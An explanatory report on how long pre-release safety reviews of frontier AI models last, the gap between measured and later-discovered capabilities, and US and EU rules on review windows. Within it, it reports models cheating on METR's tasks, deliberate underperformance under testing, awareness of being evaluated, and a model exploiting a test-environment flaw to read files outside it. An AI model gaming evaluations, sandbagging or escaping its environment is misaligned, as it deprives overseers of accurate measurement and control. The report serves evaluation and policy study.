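# Fixed deadlines for pre-release AI reviews and the capabilities found after release

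## What a pre-release review measures and why the result can become outdated

A pre-release review tests an AI model before its developer offers it to the public. Developers test their own models, and some also let in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and non-profit groups such as METR. These reviewers concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI systems. They look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. They have a limited period to do this, called the review window. Their findings can affect which safeguards the developer adds and whether the release goes ahead.

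A review result can go out of date even if the model never changes. Suppose reviewers have two weeks to test a new model, and they test whether it can break into a simulated company network. It fails on all five attempts. The reviewers report the failure, and the developer releases the model. Three months later, a security firm runs the model on the same task with better supporting software and ten times as much computation, and it succeeds on four out of five attempts. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds, are the same in both tests.

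That example is invented, but AISI has seen something similar in its own tests. One of them is a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). A review that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded that every model failed.

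### How reviewers test a capability

Reviewers start by choosing tasks. They cannot ask a model to attack a real power station, so they build stand-ins. In cybersecurity the usual one is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a target computer system. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says this format is practical because a program can check whether the model found the flag. Reviewers keep one set of tasks for practice and another for the final score, because if they tuned their methods on the scored tasks, the result would overstate the model's ability.

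A language model on its own only produces text, so reviewers next need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and a way to work in steps. The scaffold gives the model the task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. Reviewers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can on the task, which is called elicitation. They may rewrite the instructions, add tools, pick the best of several answers or have copies of the model criticise each other. They may also fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and notes that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

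Every attempt needs a stopping point, which is set by the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write. This budget also serves as a measure of computing effort. In an example protocol for testing whether models can act on their own, METR (2024) recommended spending at least twice what it would cost to pay a human for the task. Reviewers also have to repeat attempts, because the same model with the same instructions can succeed once and fail the next time. Five attempts provide little evidence, since a model with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. Five straight failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 45%.

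McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe a full evaluation set-up in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. All the models used the same basic scaffold, had between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the tasks, and could submit up to 999 answers. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, it learned after every submission whether the answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the scaffold had saved the answer. Programs checked the software and mathematics answers, and another language model graded the rest.

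The team then plotted a capability curve, which shows the success rate at every budget up to the cap. For a pass-or-fail task the calculation is simple:

success rate at budget t = attempts that had succeeded by t tokens ÷ all attempts

If the score is still rising when the test reaches its budget cap, the final score is only a lower bound, and a bigger budget would probably have produced a higher one.

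Scoring also involves reading failed attempts and sorting them by cause, as METR (2024) asks reviewers to do in its elicitation guidelines. Some failures are spurious, such as when the scaffold cut off the instructions or the model submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Reviewers should fix these problems and run the task again, or count the attempts as successes. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix, and they count as failures if an honest effort on the practice tasks has not fixed them. Some habits fall in between because they help on some tasks and hurt on others, like checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. METR called its categories "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. Two competent teams could sort the same transcripts differently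 and report different scores.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a review measured and what the same model later turns out to do:

elicitation gap = later demonstrated performance − performance in the review

Both figures must refer to the same weights and the same task. In the invented case the gap is 80 percentage points, from 0% to 80%, though some of that could be luck, with only five attempts on each side. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so "the same weights" here means the same starting weights. The gap includes any improvement a user gets by training the tested weights a little further, but not improvement from a new version released by the developer.

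Better scaffolds are one of four main sources of the gap between what a review finds and what a model can do later, and these scaffolds increasingly come from other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones whose weights stayed fixed. The best scaffolds corrected about 83% of the weaker models' errors on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions. A model can therefore improve after its review because of a scaffold written by another model that did not exist at the time.

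Larger token budgets can also reveal capabilities that a review missed. AISI found that in cybersecurity and software, the tokens needed grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which tend to be the ones that worry reviewers. As token prices fall, more people can afford budgets that only a large company could afford at the time of the review.

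The third source is fine-tuning, and the last is the methods that users come up with. A review team tries the methods it knows, but a popular model has a vast number of users who try their own. AISI acknowledges that users can change what a model does "in unforeseeable ways". *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

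### What can be mistaken for the gap

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, and reviewers may test a different checkpoint from the one the developer releases. AISI received two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and used the older one in its initial evaluation. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the newer one became the first model to solve both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The two reports covered different weights under the same product name, so anyone who compared them by name alone would wrongly conclude that the same model had improved after its review.

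A bypassed safeguard can also look like a new ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as a failure. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an ordinary benchmark cannot distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that misunderstood the request or whose safety training suppressed the skill. For this reason, AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version without the trained refusals, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that companies publish results both with and without safeguards. If reviewers measured 60% on the helpful-only version and a user later tricks the public version into scoring 60%, the elicitation gap is zero. The safeguard failed, which may be just as dangerous but needs a different fix.

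Deliberate underperformance can also hide a model's abilities from reviewers. A developer could train a model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying skill, or a model could come to hold back under testing without anyone intending it. More effort from reviewers should ordinarily narrow the gap between measured and actual ability, but extra tokens may not help if the model is set up to fail. METR suggests that reviewers rehearse on a "password-locked" model, which shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Hofstätter and colleagues trained such models to test which elicitation methods could recover the hidden skill.

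### Revealing a capability or creating one

Researchers disagree about when a model, such as the one in the opening example, can be said to have been able to do a task all along, especially when further training is involved. Some think that further training mostly reveals abilities the model already had but seldom showed, while others think it can create new ones.

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a reward for right answers makes successful behaviour more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before such training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the model from before the training solved all 29, so the training had made rare successes common. The paper also found that much longer training added modest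 reasoning ability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers stronger evidence that training can create a new ability. It describes a family of problems that a small model never solved, even with 128 tries at each, but solved completely after training in stages. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question of whether training creates new abilities as open.

Part of the dispute is about words, and Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to fix them. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to a huge range of texts, so asking what it could ever produce is not much use. They ask instead what it can produce in practice with a finite budget, and call this its "accessible support". Training that makes behaviour within that set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation.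 Their mathematics shows why elicitation can still look dramatic. For two possible answers a and b, under reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its original behaviour,

ln(new odds of a over b) = ln(old odds) + (reward of a − reward of b) ÷ β

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model in place. An answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than its rival overtakes it once the last term passes ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Test scores can jump at that point although the model has gained nothing it could not already produce. The definition has an awkward consequence for regulators, though. A skill that is absent in 128 tries might turn up in 100,000, so the line between revealing and creating moves with the budget.

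*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason for regulators to distinguish a hidden skill from a missing one. The two can produce identical test scores, but someone with few resources may be able to unlock a hidden skill, while teaching a missing one takes more information and is easier to predict. The paper's measure adds up, example by example, how much worse the model predicts during training than it does at the end. A small total alongside a large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill. *Bits That Count* applies the measure and finds that a single training example can sometimes release a large part of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement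 from full fine-tuning.

Scaffolds raise the same issue. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained to work without a scaffold performed worse than same-sized models that had one. It also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that some scaffolds can carry out searches that a model limited to short reasoning cannot. In such cases, testing the model alone would not reveal what it can do with the scaffold.

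A regulator has reason to count both hidden skills and skills that someone has to teach the model. Hidden skills are more urgent because almost anyone might discover them by accident. But a skill that has to be taught still matters if the model gives a well-funded group a head start, particularly if it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and keep.

### What a failed test shows

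Testing can prove that a model can do a task, but not that it can't, because testers with a different scaffold, a larger budget or more time might get it to succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and nobody can observe every way of trying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst possible.

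A model's failure at a task is still evidence that it lacks the capability, and the evidence is stronger when evaluators have tried harder to get it to succeed. Performance that stays flat while the budget grows tenfold is more reassuring than performance that is still rising. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits or poor handling of the model's memory can also cause a plateau. *Declare and Justify* (2024) treats adequate elicitation as an assumption that evaluators should state and defend. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have a second team try to find one.

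Another answer is to add a safety margin for gains that come after the review. METR judged in 2024 that a model scoring below one hour on its scale of task length was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold. That judgment no longer covers frontier models. AISI estimates that they complete cybersecurity tasks about two hours long 80% of the time, even with a small token budget.

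The post *when does capability elicitation bound risk* sets a stricter standard, under which testers' failure to elicit a dangerous capability shows that the risk is limited only if the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors might well be more capable than any lone terrorist likely to try. But the comparison assumes that the model and its surroundings stay as they were during the test, which is no longer true after three months of new scaffolds and cheaper tokens. For models on a developer's own secure servers, the post suggests dividing the deployment into shorter periods and assessing each one separately.

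## How long reviewers get and what the rules require

Developers have usually given outside testers of recent frontier models between three working days and three weeks. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. The developer then decides who tests the model, which version they get and for how long. The US has now set a maximum review window of 30 days, while the EU has set a minimum of 20 business days, which is nearly the same length.

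### Documented access periods

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access periods that developers and testers have made public. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the research. Miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and tells readers who need certainty to check the original sources.

Other documents support several of the entries. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's own report on a new model) gives AISI's review time as three working days. It also gives the dates on which Apollo Research, which tests models for misaligned behaviour, received the model. METR's note on GPT-4.5, copied on Longterm Wiki, confirms that METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before release. Charnock and colleagues give the same "less than a week" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other review lengths up to April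 2026 are based on miclchen's quotations from system cards, technical reports and METR's write-ups.

The rest of the table covers three later models. METR (2026) describes its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and Ticong's (2026) *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cover GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. The table also includes two more testers, CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. A dash means that the source in the last column doesn't include that information.

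| Model | Tester | Access before release | Final checkpoint tested? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Outside groups | "a number of weeks" | – | miclchen |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | METR | 12 days | – | miclchen |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | – | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | No, an earlier one | miclchen; Longterm Wiki |
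| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | – | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Under a week | No, an early snapshot | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | An earlier one for part of the work | miclchen; METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | – | miclchen |
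| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | No, an early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | An early one, then a second | Anthropic; miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
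| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | – | Yes | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | AISI | Some, length – | – | ITPro |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None | No | Ticong |

The figures do not all measure the same thing. For o1-preview, the six days run from when METR got the model to when it stopped testing. For GPT-5, METR got its first checkpoint 28 days before release, delivered preliminary results after 22 days and described the work as taking three weeks. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days. The table covers only models with a published review period, so it may not represent the industry. GPT-4o is missing because OpenAI gave only the overall dates of its outside testing, which began about two and a half months before launch, and did not say how long any one tester had.

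Among the entries that give a duration, only METR's work on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 lasted longer than two weeks. AISI had eight days with one of Anthropic's Opus models, but only three working days with another released ten weeks later. Testers have acknowledged how little they can do in such periods. After its days of testing o1-preview, METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and described their findings as preliminary and their assessment as partial.

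The early snapshots in the table matter less if someone checks them against the final model. AISI did this for Opus 4.6 and told Anthropic that its conclusions appeared to hold for the released version. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for faulty tasks by reading through an earlier checkpoint's failed attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only entry where a tester clearly had the final checkpoint. METR also had a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but it still could not robustly measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This was because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. OpenAI had to approve the report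 before METR could publish it. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

METR has continued to test newer models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, but the list doesn't include access periods.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

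Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, ten days before the release on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, and such awareness may make a model behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint summary that readers should not count the testing as evidence for or against the model.

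AISI ran into the same difficulty but still published findings. In its three working days, it tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research inside a company and found no cases. The model mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. AISI warned that this awareness complicated its results and that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

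AISI compared Opus 4.6 with two older models, which suggests that it had most of its tests ready, whereas Apollo would have had to build new ones. A short window favours tests the reviewer already has, and Charnock and colleagues list being able to design tests for a particular model as one of the main benefits of a longer window. Apollo's statement gives no estimate of how long the new experiments would have taken, so the case does not show that 20 business days would have been enough.

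### Executive Order 14409

A review clock is a rule that fixes when a review starts, what pauses or extends it, and what happens when time runs out. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains only part of such a rule. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which the government would get early access to the most capable models. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that the developer and the government choose together to get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

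An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Trump pulled that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The June version cut the review period to 30 days and added a clause saying that it doesn't create a mandatory licence or permit, though the framework had also been voluntary in the draft.

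The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which can come well before the public release. If a developer plans to release its model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, government access could start on 1 September at the earliest. Officials would have 44 days before the public release if they kept their access while partners used the model, but the order has no provision on whether they do. The gap between the two releases can also be very short. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to all its paying users "over the coming days".

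The order applies only after the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of cyber capabilities, that a model is a "covered frontier model". A model whose only worrying skill was in biology would not be covered. Developers may ask for a decision while a model is still in development, but the order sets no deadline for the answer. Earlier US rules and the EU's AI Act used the amount of computation in training as a threshold, which a developer can work out in advance. Because the order's threshold is classified, a developer may not know whether to leave 30 days in its schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check.

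The period is a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before the partner release would comply. The order provides no grounds for extending the period and sets no explicit default if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. Because the order disclaims any permit requirement, the natural reading is that the release goes ahead.

### The EU Code of Practice and AEF-1

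Developers that have signed the EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. An appendix, which miclchen quotes, puts the appropriate time at 20 business days or more "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

That sentence doesn't specify when the period starts. It makes sense to count from the day the evaluators get a model they can use, because the time is for evaluation work. The period is a minimum, so evaluators who want longer need no special grounds. On the twentieth day, nobody has to reach a decision, and the developer gains no new right to release. The word "most" leaves a developer some room to argue that a particular risk or method needs less time.

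The Code is also vague about what evaluators can do with their time. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they propose a level of access for each. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, which might be enough for a minor update. At the highest, they can also inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which suits a large jump in capability. Evaluators given twenty days at the lowest level couldn't use some of the elicitation methods that a determined user of an open-weight model could try.

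AEF-1 is a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to the passage miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to complete every stage of an evaluation when the system is substantially novel. This minimum is less strict than the Code's because it describes what good work tends to need, and it applies to new kinds of system more than to updates. The passage sets no start date, no rule on extensions and no default outcome if time runs out. Its practical use is in negotiation, since an evaluator can point to an agreed standard when a developer offers four days.

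### Why a maximum and a minimum do opposite things

Twenty business days take up 26 to 28 calendar days if there are no public holidays, so the American and European figures differ by less than a week. Let d be the number of calendar days a reviewer gets. Then the two rules are roughly

US order: d ≤ 30

EU Code: d ≥ 26 to 28

AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 would be well within the US limit but 17 short of the EU figure of 20 business days. A six-month review would meet the EU figure but exceed the US limit. Nearly every numbered entry in the table above is within the US limit but below the EU figure. GPT-5 comes closest to being an exception. METR would have had exactly 20 business days with it if METR's access lasted from the first checkpoint until the day before release, although the evaluation itself took only three weeks.

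A maximum review period protects a developer from an agency that keeps asking for another week, but it doesn't help a reviewer whom the developer gives only three days. Preventing a rushed launch takes a minimum period, which restrains the developer without requiring reviewers ever to finish. A government worried about both problems would need both limits, plus a default rule for what happens when time runs out.

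A developer can comply with both rules by giving all its testers the same four weeks. If the US government insisted on exclusive access first, the two periods would run consecutively and take about eight weeks.

### The unpublished US framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline and kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is unclassified and unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute also names Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the details. The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to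 release information about the framework. It may well specify when the 30 days start and what can extend them, but outsiders cannot check.

The government's actions before the framework was ready give some idea of how a review might end. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. The shutdown lasted 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. Twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

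Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the administration. OpenAI's compliance was legally voluntary, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, the default in the GPT-5.6 case looks like the reverse of the order's, because the broad release waited until the government was satisfied.

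In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concludes more narrowly from the same episode that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it expires. She wants the period to have a fixed maximum length, after which release goes ahead unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

The position of foreign testers is also unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to ITPro, AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and Ticong relays a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. Mythos 5.1 did have some outside testing. Anthropic mentions a partner that saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. AISI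 had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Conner's open questions include whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A complete ban is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra. A request to let American agencies test first would fit both cases if OpenAI left time for a second tester and Anthropic did not. The order puts the federal government ahead of "other trusted partners", but it does not mention foreign institutes, so it is unclear whether they count as partners.

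### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a statutory deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under an approval rule, a developer has to wait if the regulator is late, unless the law treats a missed deadline as approval. The effect of such a bill therefore depends heavily on any deadline it sets for the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but it would still let the government block a model.

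The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could begin work while a model was still in training, so the length of the final review window would matter less. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but this delay does not limit the time for reviewing any one model.

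## Three views on how long a review should last

The American order roughly matches the view that a review should have a short, fixed deadline, and the EU Code roughly matches the view that it should have a guaranteed minimum length. Under a third view, a review would have no set length and would end when the results stop changing or show that the model is dangerous. None of the current rules works this way, but AISI has been developing the measurements this approach would need.

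### A short, fixed deadline

Technology companies reportedly pushed to cut the 90 days in the May 2026 draft of the US order to 14, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, a report by the news agency AFP published in The Standard. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly called the president on the day of the planned signing to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the US in its race with China. Officials said he feared that a voluntary review could later become mandatory.

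LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes the signed order as virtually the same as the draft, except that the review period was cut to 30 days. Just Security also treats the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement as new, while The Standard reports that the draft had one. Sacks called the new version "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

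Whether a 30-day review avoids delay depends on how long a finished model already waits before release. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint from OpenAI 28 days before launch, so a 30-day review would have fitted almost entirely into the time the company was already taking, while a 90-day review would have run well past the launch date.

A 90-day review is also long compared with the time between releases. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes the cut as probably a good change because 90 days is "more than an entire product cycle". R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that puts the median gap between a leading lab's frontier models at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. A 30-day review now takes up 61% of that gap, more than the 53% a 90-day review would have taken up in 2023.

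A review longer than the gap does not have to reduce the number of releases, because an agency can review several models at once:

average number of models under review = length of review ÷ gap between releases

For one developer at the 2026 pace, that comes to 1.8 models under review at a time if reviews last 90 days, and 0.6 if they last 30. Five such developers would have about nine models under review with 90-day reviews and three with 30-day reviews. Each developer could still release a model every 49 days with 90-day reviews if the agency had enough staff. But each model would come out 90 days after it was ready, and its successor would be finished by then.

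These figures assume that every release needs a review, but Sacks said that the order should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to each new version number. If he is right, the argument from release pace is much weaker. A government that reviews two or three unusual models a year can spend longer on each, and the developer can keep releasing ordinary updates in the meantime.

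A month before Trump signed the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a shorter review in *Kicking the Tires*. They wanted developers to volunteer models with new capabilities for government testing two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would look for cyber threats and pass its findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director could draw on an emergency fund to help hospitals, election offices and others find and fix their weak points. They imagine a lab releasing a model with strong hacking skills days before the November elections, and people then blaming the model for attacks and contesting the results. They argue that a short testing period would make this less likely and would suit developers better than a mandatory regime.

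Under the proposal, CAISI only has to find enough of the model's capabilities to warn defenders, which is much easier than finding them all. But Ball and Frazier don't estimate how long defenders would then need, and a small town's election office may not be able to repair its systems in the week or so left after the tests.

#### The fear of an undeclared veto

Supporters of a deadline also want to stop a review from turning into an unannounced ban. They can point to June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process". Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, described an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting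 White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes both remarks from Politico's reporting and adds that companies were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them.

Both restrictions ended within two weeks of those remarks, so the "moratorium" was brief. But in June nobody outside the government knew how long they would last, and a company can't plan a launch around an unknown date. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), worried that officials could make politically unfavoured companies pull their models late on a Friday afternoon. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed parts of the order, said he would watch for officials using the testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products. A deadline with automatic release would make such pressure harder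 to apply, since officials would have to act openly to stop a launch.

De Mooy would go further and limit how a review can end. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay while they gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. They would have to give written reasons for each, tied to published standards. She argues for a review with known limits but doesn't say how long it should last, so a 60-day review could satisfy her as well as a 14-day one.

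#### Learning from use

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a "defined statutory timeline." It does not specify how long that would be. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

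OpenAI favors a deadline partly because it values iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and learning from each one before the next. The elicitation gap gives this argument some support. If users with new scaffolds and ideas find abilities that no review team thought of, some of the most useful information about a model appears only after release. On this view, delaying release by another month postpones the discovery without making it any safer. The argument works best for models that the developer can still change or withdraw, and it depends on the first people to find a dangerous ability reporting it instead of using it.

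In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) objects that CAISI would miss more deadlines when it had too many models to test, and that each missed deadline would let a model through. The regime, she writes, "binds least when capacity is thinnest". OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm and make them publish CAISI's findings. Khan accepts that this would be workable for most risks, but a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack.

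OpenAI wants the mandate to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. That protects the first few reviews, but not those that come when several developers release models in the same month. CAISI's budget was $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and she expects most of the difficulty to come from hiring scarce experts and building classified computing facilities. She suggests either funding enough capacity or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

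An extension of that kind is close to the bounded delay on De Mooy's list. But if an agency is simply late, De Mooy would allow the model's release unless officials invoked a legal power, while Khan would give them a little longer. As a compromise, a law could allow one extension of, say, 14 days, but only if the agency stated which tests it had left to run.

### A guaranteed minimum

One argument for a longer guaranteed period is that short reviews limit what testers can do. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run public benchmarks, try standard prompts and reuse attacks that worked on other models. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the specific model or repeat tests that went wrong.

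Testers have described these limits themselves. METR could not put a confident upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities after six days, and Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Both groups needed time for work that has to happen in order, and neither complained of having too few people.

Suppose a team runs a set of hacking tasks and the model fails most of them. Someone has to read the transcripts, fix any fault in the scaffold and run the tasks again, and the new transcripts may show another fault that the first one had hidden. If each round takes three working days, a team can complete only one round in a three-day review, but six full rounds in 20 working days. Hiring more people speeds up the reading, but they can't read the second set of transcripts until the second run is done.

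More time also protects developers from false alarms. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can repeat their work are less likely to overstate a model's dangerous abilities. For example, a rushed tester who missed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would have reported a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the one METR got by counting cheating as failure.

Charnock and colleagues defend the EU Code's figure of 20 business days, arguing that it gives testers time to design, debug and repeat their evaluations, and that the public will put more trust in results from outsiders who had enough time. They assume staffing stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. They take the number from the Code without comparing it with 10 or 40 days, so they make a much stronger case that three days is too few than that 20 is enough.

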